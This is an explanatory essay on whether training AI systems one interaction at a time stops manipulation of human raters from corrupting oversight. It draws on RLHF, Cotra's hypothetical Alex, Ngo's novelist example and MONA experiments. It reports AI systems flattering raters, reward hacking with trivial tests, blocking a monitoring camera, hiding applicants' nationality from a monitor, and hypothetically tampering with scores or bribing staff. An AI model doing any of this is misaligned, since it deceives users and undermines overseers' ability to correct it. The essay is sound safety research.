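# Why manipulation confined to single interactions can still corrupt oversight over time

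## How an AI trained one interaction at a time is rated and retrained

Many AI systems learn from ratings of their answers. An overseer, which can be a person, a group or another AI system, rates an answer, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The same ratings are used to correct the system when it goes wrong. A known weakness of this method is that an answer can also earn a high rating by flattering the overseer, sounding more certain than it should or leaving out something awkward. Manipulation here means raising a rating by exploiting the overseer's weaknesses rather than by giving a better answer, whether or not anyone intends it.

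Some safety researchers propose to limit the damage from manipulation by training a system only on the rating of its present answer, so that training never rewards a plan to manipulate the overseer over weeks or months. Manipulation would then stay inside a single interaction, meaning one bounded exchange that ends with a rating. The dispute is about whether small manipulations across many interactions, none of them part of a plan, could still weaken the overseer's ability to notice and correct errors.

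In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that gives advice on money, work and family matters. The same fifty people rate its answers every month. At the end of each month, the company retrains the assistant on their ratings and gives the new version to both users and raters.

### One month of ratings

A user writes that she wants to leave her salaried job and put her savings into a café, and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant drafts two answers. One praises her courage, calls the plan solid and wishes her luck. The other points out that her savings cover four months of rent and suggests trying a weekend market stall first. A rater reads both and picks the better one before anyone knows how the café will do.

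The procedure is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Each comparison is recorded as the user's prompt, the two answers, and a label for the one the rater preferred (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025). The preference data is a month of these records, or 40,000 if each of the fifty raters makes forty comparisons a day for twenty days.

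That is still too few to steer training directly, because training needs scores for huge numbers of fresh answers that no rater will ever read. So the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns every answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted odds. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out,

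P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose the raters pick the praising answer over the frank one 60% of the time in cases like the café. The score gap that best fits this is about 0.4 in favour of praise. The formula doesn't measure whether the advice was sound. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, so the gap reflects whatever influenced them, whether good judgement or a liking for compliments.

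The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model. This step can exaggerate the raters' preference. They favoured the praising answer only 60 to 40, but training for a higher score pushes the assistant towards giving that answer nearly every time. The main limit is the penalty that developers usually add for straying far from the previous version. In April the updated assistant answers users, the fifty raters compare its new answers, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a retraining round.

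Developers have good reason to repeat the cycle. The first reward model learned from the first system's mostly mediocre answers, so its predictions become unreliable for the better answers that come later, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to collect comparisons on the updated system's answers, mix them with the existing data, and train new reward models and systems on the mixture. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting systems to ones trained on a fixed dataset. That project typically repeated the process weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). OpenAI updates ChatGPT less often. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. A monthly round is therefore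 realistic, since it falls between these two rates.

The invented company is a simplification, because its assistant has fifty raters and no other reward signal. This probably makes it more fragile than a commercial assistant. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and one signal can restrain another. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI judged that the update as a whole had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

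### A discount factor of zero

In reinforcement learning, a system's training objective usually counts later rewards as well as the present one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones weigh:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, the rating of the next answer counts for 90% of its full value and the rating of the one after that for 81%. When γ is 0, only the r₀ term remains. This is myopic training, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes as having an effective horizon of a single step. *MONA* proposes combining it with the overseer's own forecasts of which actions will prove useful.

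*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of why training on single interactions is attractive. A recommender system can show conspiracy material to a user, Bob. He hates it at first, and the system receives −100. But the exposure makes him a believer, and each later showing earns +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so an objective that adds up three or more rewards favours converting Bob. An objective that stops after one step includes only the −100, so the system leaves him alone. More generally, if influencing a person in some way takes at least N steps, a system with a training horizon shorter than N cannot do it during training.

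Ordinary RLHF already comes close to this when an assistant gives one answer per conversation. One rating covers the whole answer, even if it runs to several hundred words, and the next conversation starts afresh. Carroll and colleagues therefore list RLHF for language models among the set-ups that resemble a myopic objective. They add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic, and an older experiment partly supports this warning.

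In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple learning programs play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the present round than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round added a full point. A program with γ = 0, which counts only the present round's reward, should therefore defect every time, and the plain policy-gradient learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained a population of learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation now appeared often, although every learner still had γ = 0. A different algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs even without the outer loop, apparently because its present and previous moves were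 correlated and it credited the present move with reward that came from the previous one.

The advice company could make the outer-loop mistake without noticing. If it trained ten versions of the assistant, gave each one three months with the raters, and kept the one with the highest ratings at the end, its choice would reward any behaviour that had made the raters easier to please by the third month, even though every version had a discount factor of zero. OpenAI's practice of trying a candidate update on a small number of users before launch also selects on deployed behaviour, though far more weakly. The example here assumes that the company does no such selection and only retrains the one assistant it has.

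### Thinking ahead under a short horizon

Myopic training limits which rewards count, but it does not determine how the trained system reasons. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates several properties that people often conflate as "myopia": giving no thought to the future, placing no value on it, and ignoring one's own effects on it. In its chess example, a language model scored only on predicting the next move in a recorded game still predicts better if it looks ahead to how the opponent will respond several moves later.

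Good advice about the café requires reasoning about next winter's takings, and a myopically trained assistant may do this very well because raters reward it immediately. It may also learn to predict what a rater will enjoy reading. A discount factor of zero does not produce myopic thinking, meaning reasoning that never looks past the present exchange, and such thinking would make the assistant's advice worse.

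More worryingly, a system trained on a short-sighted objective may not end up with short-sighted aims. Farquhar and colleagues concede that although their method removes the reward for strategies that span several steps, a system could pick up such a strategy elsewhere, for instance from a "character" that its developers gave it. That danger is real, but it is separate from the dispute about accumulation, which is most interesting when the assistant has no aim of manipulating its raters, because a short horizon should help most then.

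### An effect without an incentive

Carroll and colleagues distinguish between an assistant influencing its raters and training giving it an incentive to do so. By their definition, an assistant influences a person if the person's way of evaluating things develops differently than it would have with an inactive assistant. Training creates an incentive for this influence only if every policy that is optimal under the training objective has it.

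Their definition of incentive is deliberately broad and covers cases where the influence is only a by-product of the action with the highest reward. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a system has an incentive to control something only if controlling it directly would raise the quantity that training rewards. They prove that their method leaves a system with an incentive to control its present rating but not any later ones. The narrower definition is the useful one here because it separates the two things in dispute, influence over the present rating and influence over later ones. An assistant with γ = 0 has an incentive to get a good rating today, whether honestly or by manipulation, but no incentive to change how anyone will rate it later.

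The March update can still change May's ratings. In March the praising answer about the café wins more often than it loses, and the company trains the assistant accordingly. In April the fifty raters read several thousand warm, encouraging answers. Some of them begin to find plain answers cold. Others come to believe a claim that the answers keep repeating, such as that most cafés break even within six months. In May these raters mark down a frank answer about a restaurant. Rerunning the March update without the May ratings would give exactly the same result, because the update doesn't use them. It therefore gave the assistant no incentive to influence the May ratings, but it helped change them anyway. Krueger and colleagues warn in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and that it may still occur incidentally.

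The story shows only that such an effect is possible. Real raters might not shift at all, or might shift the other way. Clickbait, the standard example of influence under a one-step horizon, works in the opposite direction, because a lurid headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system trained only on the next click keeps serving clickbait because the loss of trust falls outside its horizon. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Raters who grew sick of compliments would be a similar case, and their reaction would be good for the quality of oversight.

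### Three ways the effect could last

A flattering answer that fooled one rater once would hardly matter. Oversight decays only if some effect of the interaction lasts after it ends, which could happen in three places.

The first is the ratings. Raters make mistakes, but if half of the fifty raters overrate an answer and the other half underrate it by as much, the average is still right. Bias is error in one direction, so it doesn't average out. If nearly all raters overrate answers that praise them, hiring more raters of the same sort will not remove the bias.

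The raters' beliefs could also change over time, depending on persistence, the share of a shift in belief that remains when the rater begins the next interaction. At zero persistence, earlier answers cannot affect later judgements. When persistence is high, small shifts in the same direction add up across interactions.

Finally, the preference records from March remain in the training data after the month ends. Developers commonly mix old comparisons with new ones, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* mentions that the makers of Llama 2 kept 1.5 million early comparison pairs in the mixture throughout the process. The newer records come from answers that the retrained assistant wrote, so past ratings influence which answers the raters compare. When an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs in this way, Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced distributional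 shift.

The routes can operate separately. If a rater realises in May that the praise was empty, the March labels remain unchanged. Deleting those labels, in turn, doesn't change what the company's raters now believe.

Some argue that slight distortions can corrupt oversight when they are repeated over thousands of interactions and carried through many rounds of retraining, even though no single answer is intended to do so. On this view, a short training horizon removes the reward for long-term schemes but leaves much of the harm in place.

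The other camp holds that if a manipulation has to succeed within one interaction, overseers can detect it in that interaction and train it away. These researchers mainly fear strategies spread over many steps that no overseer could recognise, and they regard having to deal with single-interaction manipulation instead as a large improvement.

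## The case that small manipulations add up

The case for accumulation doesn't need a scheming assistant. It rests on four premises, which for the advice company come to this:

1. Misleading answers sometimes earn more now. Some of the time, raters prefer the flattering or overconfident answer to the sounder one.
2. The resulting errors share a direction. Raters overrate the same kinds of answer.
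3. Something carries the errors forward. March's answers still colour what the raters believe in May, or March's comparisons still sit in the training data.
4. Correction draws on the same overseers or data. When the company looks for mistakes, it asks the raters whose judgement has shifted, or it consults the records they produced.

If misleading answers were never rewarded more than frank ones, the frank answer about the café would win at least as often as the praising one, so retraining would not push the assistant towards praise. The assistant might still mislead people by mistake.

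Now suppose misleading answers do get higher ratings, but raters err in different directions. Some fall for compliments and others for a stern tone. The reward model fits the average of their choices, so it learns little from either weakness, and the company can reduce the remaining noise by collecting more ratings.

If nothing carried the errors forward, the company's problem would stay constant instead of growing. Its raters might overrate praise by ten points in both March and December, which is bad for users, but the raters would be no worse at their job. If the errors carried over partially, the problem would grow and then level off. For example, if each month's answers moved the raters by one point and 90% of the accumulated shift survived into the next month, the total would level off at ten points.

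The company could also correct errors by paying people who had never used the assistant to judge a sample of its answers every six months, and trusting them over its own raters. Errors would then build up for at most six months before someone unaffected could notice them. But these outsiders would presumably like compliments as much as anyone, so they would catch only the bias that the regular raters had acquired on the job.

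Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how large the effect is. A drift of a hundredth of a point a year would satisfy all four but be too small to worry anyone. The main arguments also come from writers who were mostly worried about larger dangers, such as AI systems taking power, so their reasoning needs some adapting before it applies to an assistant with no such aim.

### Manipulation that overseers don't object to

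Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* to a long essay on AI takeover explain why misleading answers might earn more reward and why evaluators might fail to correct them. They describe a hypothetical AI system, Alex, that a company trains with human feedback on many kinds of task. Alex could get undeserved reward by editing the log of its actions before evaluators read it, interfering with the website where they enter scores, or bribing an employee with ideas good enough to earn a promotion. It could also use the much milder method of exploiting the evaluators' biases.

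Cotra is unsure whether Alex would ever try the break-in, which she considers more speculative than the milder methods. People find tampering alarming, so if they discovered it, they would penalise Alex heavily or make a larger effort to retrain it. The milder methods are less risky because people may not recognise them as bad even when they see them. These methods may also be easier, since a company with decent security leaves few openings for tampering.

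This matters to whether small manipulations add up, whatever Alex's motives are. If the company keeps correcting what overseers object to, the manipulations that remain will be the ones nobody minds. For instance, a reviewer would immediately strike out an invented endorsement of the café plan from a famous restaurateur, but would probably leave the assistant's warm tone alone and may even have asked for it. So a company's success in removing blatant manipulation is weak evidence that it can remove the mild kind.

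Cotra considers several remedies and thinks each would help somewhat. One is to have better-informed people do the rating. For example, Alex might talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while people who know better score its honesty. In a caricature of this approach, third-graders talk to Alex and sixth-graders rate it, then sixth-graders talk to it and ninth-graders rate it, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn to expect a wiser judge every time and be honest to be safe. But Alex could act as though the best available judges were always watching and still mislead them wherever they were wrong. Cotra argues that if the Catholic Church had trained such a system in the 1400s with its most brilliant scholars as raters, complete honesty would not have been the system's best strategy.

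Another remedy is to make the system justify its answers. This works well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can easily settle whether an answer is right. In policy or economics, evaluators have to weigh less conclusive evidence, and the most persuasive argument is often not the most correct one. The same problem tends to arise with advice about cafés, jobs and families.

The remedy aimed most directly at errors that share a direction is to use many different kinds of rater. Cotra compares this to an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect gems in a maze. All the gems in training were yellow, and the agent learned to go after yellow things. Gems of many colours would probably have taught it to go after gems. Similarly, raters with different politics, knowledge and prejudices might teach a system to ignore their individual quirks. Cotra grants that a system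 unsure whether a liberal or a conservative will rate it may well behave more honestly, but she says it could pick up cues about who is rating, and that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

How much diversity helps therefore depends on what the system can infer about its rater. The advice company's fifty raters judge answers to other people's prompts, so the café owner's message reveals little about them, and their political leanings might largely cancel. When users rate their own conversations, as with the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added in 2025, the prompt contains cues about the rater. Users with opposite politics then both reward agreement with themselves, so even though their errors point in opposite directions on every political question, the system learns from both to agree with whoever is asking.

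Cotra argues from an imagined system, Alex, and reports no experiment. Alex understands that people are training it, and much of her reasoning concerns what such a system would work out. Her claim that flattery is nearly universal doesn't depend on Alex having this understanding, but it is an empirical claim that she presents as plausible without demonstrating it.

### The novelist that writes one paragraph at a time

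A short horizon is meant to keep a system's later actions from affecting its present rating. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that this separation fails for any system capable enough to be worth training.

Ngo begins with the burden that myopic training places on the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for results. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, only had to recognise a won game, and the program learned which moves had led to the win. Myopic training uses a discount factor of zero, so the immediate rating of a move has to include everything the move is worth. The overseer must therefore judge how useful an action will be before the results are known, and this judgement is called approval. Ngo thinks that if AlphaGo's developers had needed to understand the merits of every move before training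 the program to make it, they would have finished years or decades later.

He then shows that approval can reward long-term planning just as ordinary reward does. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. For any M, one can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A far-sighted system that adds up these rewards with discount factor γ will value action a at exactly M(s, a), because the amount subtracted now returns as the value of the best next action. Suppose the overseer gives a paragraph 8 points and would give the best possible next paragraph 10. With γ at 0.9, the equivalent reward is 8 − 9 = −1, and the long-run value is −1 + 0.9 × 10, which is 8 again. The myopic system and the far-sighted one therefore have the same best policy.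 If planning ahead helps one of them to find it, planning ahead helps the other too.

The equivalence alone proves little about danger. As one commenter objected, it holds even for approval scores drawn at random, and nobody expects random scores to produce a dangerous planner. The danger depends on how the overseer chooses the scores. Ngo adds that the equivalence applies only if the system cannot influence its own training, and the dispute is about that kind of influence. So his argument about manipulation needs a further step, which he makes with an example.

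A developer wants a system that writes bestselling novels. To remove any incentive to manipulate, the developer lets it write only one paragraph at a time, assuming that no single paragraph can sway a reader. The system plans a whole novel that is good but also contains propaganda in favour of AI, spread over many paragraphs. The overseer has to rate the opening paragraph. Its quality depends largely on what it sets up, so the overseer tries to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda before the system has written it, is slightly persuaded, and rates the opening slightly higher than it deserves. Training then strengthens whatever produced the opening, including the plan to manipulate the overseer.

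Ngo argues that the overseer can't just foresee in general terms that the novel will contain propaganda and mark it down, because the propaganda could be part of why the book would sell. The overseer can't find out whether it is without thinking through its effect on readers. The overseer also can't simply avoid the passages that would be manipulative. An overseer able to identify those in advance could resist them under ordinary training too, and wouldn't need a short horizon.

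The remaining hope is that the overseer foresees the later paragraphs only roughly. Ngo argues that foresight detailed enough to evaluate a detailed plan is also detailed enough to reproduce the manipulation in it. With coarser foresight, the overseer can never reward a plan whose success depends on such details, so the resulting system will lose out to systems that learned from actual results. A developer could avoid both problems only if manipulation were more fragile than ordinary work, so that a rough forecast disrupted the manipulation but left the rest intact. Ngo thinks this is unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. He suspects that manipulation is the less fragile of the two, because persuasion usually survives some imprecision, whereas rewarding a system for making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket requires the overseer to foresee months ahead exactly which ones the rocket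 will need.

The overseer could also wait until the novel is finished and then rate each paragraph separately. Ngo calls this semi-myopia and concedes that it makes judging much easier. But it also lets the manipulation affect the ratings more directly, because an overseer who has read the propaganda will rate all the paragraphs that led up to it more favorably. The overseer then credits earlier steps much as a far-sighted training algorithm would.

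The dilemma seems strongest for long projects and weaker for the kind of answer the advice company sells. A rater judging advice about a café needs to know whether savings worth four months of rent are enough, which she can decide without imagining the assistant's next hundred messages. Even a rocket engineer can often approve a bolt because it meets a standard, without picturing the launch. Rohin Shah, who defended approval in the discussion of Ngo's argument, doubted that people usually judge actions by predicting their consequences. Ngo was also more tentative than the dilemma may suggest. He described himself as leaning towards his position, and he wanted developers to add some myopic supervision to a largely far-sighted process.

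His argument still exposes a weakness that matters for slow decay and remains even when the system plans nothing. Approval depends on the forecasts that Farquhar and colleagues want from the overseer, and those forecasts depend on what the overseer already believes. A rater who has come to believe that most cafés break even within six months will approve an encouraging answer in good faith. A reward based on whether the café survived would not change with her beliefs.

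### Training a system to copy its overseer

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, named a form of myopic training that the novelist example doesn't cover. In imitative amplification, the overseer writes her own answer to a question, typically with help from copies of the system, and training rewards the system for how closely its answer matches hers. Because the reward comes from this comparison rather than from a rating, she never has to judge whether the system's answer is good or predict what it will lead to, and the system gets no reward for a paragraph of propaganda unless she would have written it herself.

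Ngo called this a reasonable point and noted it in his essay. He kept his conclusion because he didn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other machine learning methods. He also asked why the trained system would aim to match the overseer in the current step when it could just as well adopt the overseer's goal and pursue that. Hubinger thought the distinction was important, but Ngo was still unsure how much the two aims differed.

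If it works, imitation removes the reward for misleading answers, which the rest of the accumulation argument assumes. But errors can still spread. An overseer who relies on the system's help may write a model answer that repeats the system's mistaken claim about cafés, and the next version then learns to copy the claim from her. In the same discussion, a commenter, apparently Abram Demski, argued that imitation could tolerate independent errors in the answers to separate questions, but not errors that spread, such as one wrong conclusion about human values that entered into many later answers. He considered such spreading errors as bad as the problem with far-sighted training.

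### What separate approvals have in common

A commenter who appears to be Alex Turner, a researcher known online as TurnTrout, objected to Ngo's argument. He compared two systems meant to give him a fun day. The first maximises an imperfect formal measure of his fun, and he expected it to take over the world. The second takes actions he approves of, and he approves of an action if he thinks it will lead to a fun adventure. He judges each action locally, without adding up long-run reward. For the second system to become dangerous, many nearly independent approvals would have to go wrong in ways that combined into a dangerous policy. He thought this was possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

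The objection is strong if the approvals really are independent. Suppose a harmful plan has twenty steps, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance of approving all twenty is 0.1 to the power of 20, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if there is instead a 10% chance that the overseer has a single blind spot covering the whole plan, the chance that all twenty steps pass is about 10%. The overseer is equally likely to wrongly approve any one step in both cases, and the only difference is whether the mistakes have a common cause.

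Ngo answered that the approvals are not even close to independent, because the overseer asks the same question about every action. A deployed assistant gives further reasons to expect a common cause. Thousands of conversations run on copies with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a habit of flattery turns up in all of them. The same fifty raters, with the same weaknesses, then judge a sample of the answers, and one reward model applies their judgement to the rest.

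These shared causes explain a common bias, such as giving twenty flattering answers, but they don't explain a coordinated plan. A plan usually needs different actions in the right order, for example obtaining a password in one conversation and using it in another, and a shared weakness for compliments wouldn't produce that sequence. Turner also asked why manipulation should lead to power-seeking in particular, since a system can manipulate people without seeking power. Ngo replied that an overseer who wants a competitive system must reward actions that help reach valuable outcomes, and gaining power helps with most of them. Turner then realised that he had been thinking about how a trained system reasons, while Ngo had been talking about the training procedure. They left open whether overseers could penalise unauthorised power-seeking equally well under either kind of training.

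Oversight can decay, though, without the individual manipulations fitting together into a plan. A twenty-step plan fails if one step is missing, but ratings can stay biased even if many of the raters are fair. If twenty of the fifty raters recognized the praise as manipulation and rated fairly, the other thirty would still shift the average in the same direction. Turner's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that myopic approval would produce a takeover by accident, but a much weaker reason to doubt that approval could drift.

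### Deterioration in small pieces

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, describes how drift could become serious in what he calls a low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions matters much. People care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems in this setting can't corrupt their training quickly or seize resources before anyone responds. Christiano asks whether the setting is as safe as it sounds.

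He imagines a world with so many safeguards that nobody can make big changes quickly to infrastructure, government or how individuals make decisions. Such changes have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. The situation would deteriorate through a thousand small changes that nobody understood, with no single shock to reveal the danger.

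Oversight itself could deteriorate like this at the advice company. In June the raters agree more than they used to, so the company stops paying for second opinions. In September average ratings reach a record high, so it cuts the panel from fifty raters to forty. By the new year the assistant is summarising user complaints for the managers, who find its summaries clear and reassuring. Each decision is easy to reverse and looks reasonable given the ratings at the time. But if the raters agreed and gave high scores because they all liked the assistant's style, the company has been removing safeguards in response to the same error those safeguards were meant to catch.

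Christiano's picture gives the argument only limited support. He expects retraining to fix most problems in a low-stakes setting if the training objective is good enough, and he backs this with a mathematical bound on the total loss. The deterioration he fears happens where people can't understand the pieces, and so can't build an objective that counts them as bad. That could include advice on a complicated tax arrangement, which few of the company's raters could check, but not a compliment about a café, which any of them could see through if they stopped to think. For plain flattery, the case for accumulation has to rely on Cotra's more modest claim that people can see a manipulation and not mind it.

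## The case that manipulation within one interaction is manageable

Those who think manipulation within one interaction is manageable argue that a short training horizon leaves developers with an easier problem, without claiming that it prevents flattery.

This case has two main versions. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that people can judge one step far more reliably than a long chain of steps. Christiano worries about slow deterioration, but he also gave a formal argument that retraining can correct mistakes in time if no single decision matters much.

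### Planning through the overseer's forecasts

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their version of myopic training, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking, meaning undesired behaviour that earns a high reward, by noticing it and changing the reward. This stops working once overseers can't notice the behaviour.

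The team's example of an opaque strategy is a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Nobody had to worry about it, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward captures only roughly what people want, overseers can't always tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the scoring.

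Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on oversight tries to widen the beam, whereas MONA tries to give the system no reason to leave it. The difference lies in what training maximises when it adjusts the system's choice of action aₜ in situation sₜ:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

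MONA: rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

E is an average over what may happen next. In the second line, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer's forecast replaces the sum over future rewards. An assistant that spends a week on a business plan would get credit on Monday for requesting the rent figures because the overseer expects them to be useful, but it would get no extra credit for the request if the finished plan scored well on Friday.

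Their Theorem 3.1 proves that this leaves no incentive to control later states or ratings. The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A system has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training counts in the action's favour. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain runs from the present action to the present state, on to the next state, and eventually to every later reward, so the system has an incentive to control all these states and rewards.

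Under MONA, the present action still affects later states and, through them, later ratings. But training credits the action only for its effects, through the present state, on the immediate reward and the approval, and not for its effects on later ratings.

By the same proof, the incentive to manipulate today's approval remains. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, which is what the praising answer about the café does.

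They also say that the method doesn't guarantee protection against long-term schemes. The first step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer, and training would then reward it. A system might also reason about its own goals while it works and choose an action that commits its later self to them. They consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training optimized for, because few long plans look good throughout and still turn out badly, and a myopic system would find one only by chance.

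### Easy tests and trivial programs

In the team's main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, wrote the tests that would determine its own score. For each task, the model first read a programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles, and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the right output. It then wrote a program, which earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the share of those tests it passed.

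The first step had its own reward. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for being valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. This judge represents an overseer who can spot a wrong test but may miss a weak one. A model can therefore hack the task in two steps, first writing ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then writing a program that passes them all by always answering "True".

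The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times each with different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program earned afterwards. In both cases the researchers instructed the model to be a bad programmer, because Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

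Ordinary training achieved higher observed reward than MONA. Its models learned to write simple tests and then trivial programs that passed them. But the researchers had kept ten to twenty reliable tests for each problem out of training, and on these the programs from ordinary training did badly, while those from MONA did better. The MONA models had also tried easy tests during training, so they hadn't simply failed to discover the hack.

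Daniel Filan, a podcast host, pointed out a gap in this explanation when he interviewed David Lindner, a member of the team, in June 2025. If the judge scores only correctness, easy tests score as well in the first step as thorough ones, so MONA doesn't discourage them. Lindner replied that training would favour neither kind of test in that case, and the result would depend on the model's initial tendencies. He thought the judge had probably also favoured thorough tests a little, without being instructed to, but the team hadn't tried a judge that scored correctness alone.

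So the good result may depend partly on the overseer having a slight bias in the right direction. If the judge had slightly preferred easy tests, MONA would have taught the model to write them. The company's raters are biased in the wrong direction, towards praise.

The experiment also produced a single-step hack, and the outcome supports the team's optimism. Some models wrote a program that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. MONA does not prevent this hack because it takes only one step. But such programs are long, so the researchers removed the incentive to write them by deducting 0.002 points per character. A hundred extra characters lost as many points as failing two of the ten tests. The researchers could do this because anyone who reads such a program can recognise the cheating, whereas manipulation through a warm tone is much harder to recognise.

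### Tampering with a camera

The team studied longer plans with a toy problem on a small grid, where a system has to push a box into a hole monitored by a camera. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box is worth one point, so a system that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and earn another point. Systems trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while fully myopic ones pushed in one box as intended. In a later run, the researchers started with a system that already blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed the behavior.

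*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the size of the difference for a neural network, using data the team had released. Ordinary training ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, and MONA with a rate of zero. These figures were obtained with an ideal overseer that knows the value of every move. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that overseer with one that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best run again showed no hacking, but the system did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer.

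Heath's system trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have left the camera alone mainly because it had learned very little. Heath largely agrees with this reading. The work of Farquhar and colleagues passed peer review for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but Heath's paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see a demonstration in a realistic setting. The team had tried to build one, but the language models of the time initially performed too poorly for reinforcement learning to improve them.

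None of these overseers could change, which is the experiments' main limitation for the dispute about accumulation. The judge in the tests was a frozen model, the gridworld overseer was a formula, and Heath's learned overseer stayed fixed while the system trained. The experiments are good evidence that a short horizon removes the reward for tampering with later ratings, but they provide no evidence about an overseer whose judgement shifts as a side effect of reading thousands of answers.

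### Approval that comes before the results

In a third experiment, a language model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the applications from its summaries. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summaries without a monitor detecting it, but with MONA it did not.

The system went back to smuggling applicants' nationality into its summaries when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of approval. They had a frozen copy of the model decide each loan from the summary, then used the score of that decision as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, but the system soon learned to describe applicants in a more or less favourable tone according to their nationality, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. A two-step plan earned reward again because the approval for the first step already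 included the result of the second.

The team concluded that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it actually brings about. There are many options between these extremes. At the safe end, an overseer predicts whether an action would help her finish the task herself. She could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning how the system would get it. At the far end, she waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

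This rule makes flattery harder to deal with. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after the advice. A rater who sees the café close after four months will probably think less of the answer that called the plan solid. Farquhar and colleagues advise against this approach for future superhuman systems, because feedback from outcomes can reward multi-step hacks. They would rather keep the forecasts and find other ways to fight sycophancy. An overseer under MONA therefore has to recognise empty praise before its consequences appear. A developer can still track outcomes to check the overseers' forecasts, as long as the results stay out of the reward.

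### Why one step should be easier to oversee

Farquhar and colleagues base their case on the assumptions that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long sequences and that single-step hacks usually do less damage.

A single step gives a system fewer ways to mislead its overseer. If it has twenty possible actions at each step, it has twenty strategies over one step and about ten trillion over ten. A long sequence can also start with actions that look only slightly strange and end in a situation that no person has ever been in. Lindner suggested to Filan that overseers in that situation would trust the numerical score more and their own understanding less.

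The assumption about damage rests mainly on developers being able to keep steps small enough that no single one has much effect on the world. Farquhar and colleagues add that rewards for outcomes far in the future encourage a system to gather power and resources, which help with almost any long-term aim. They think a hack that has to earn its reward within one step is more likely to produce something merely useless.

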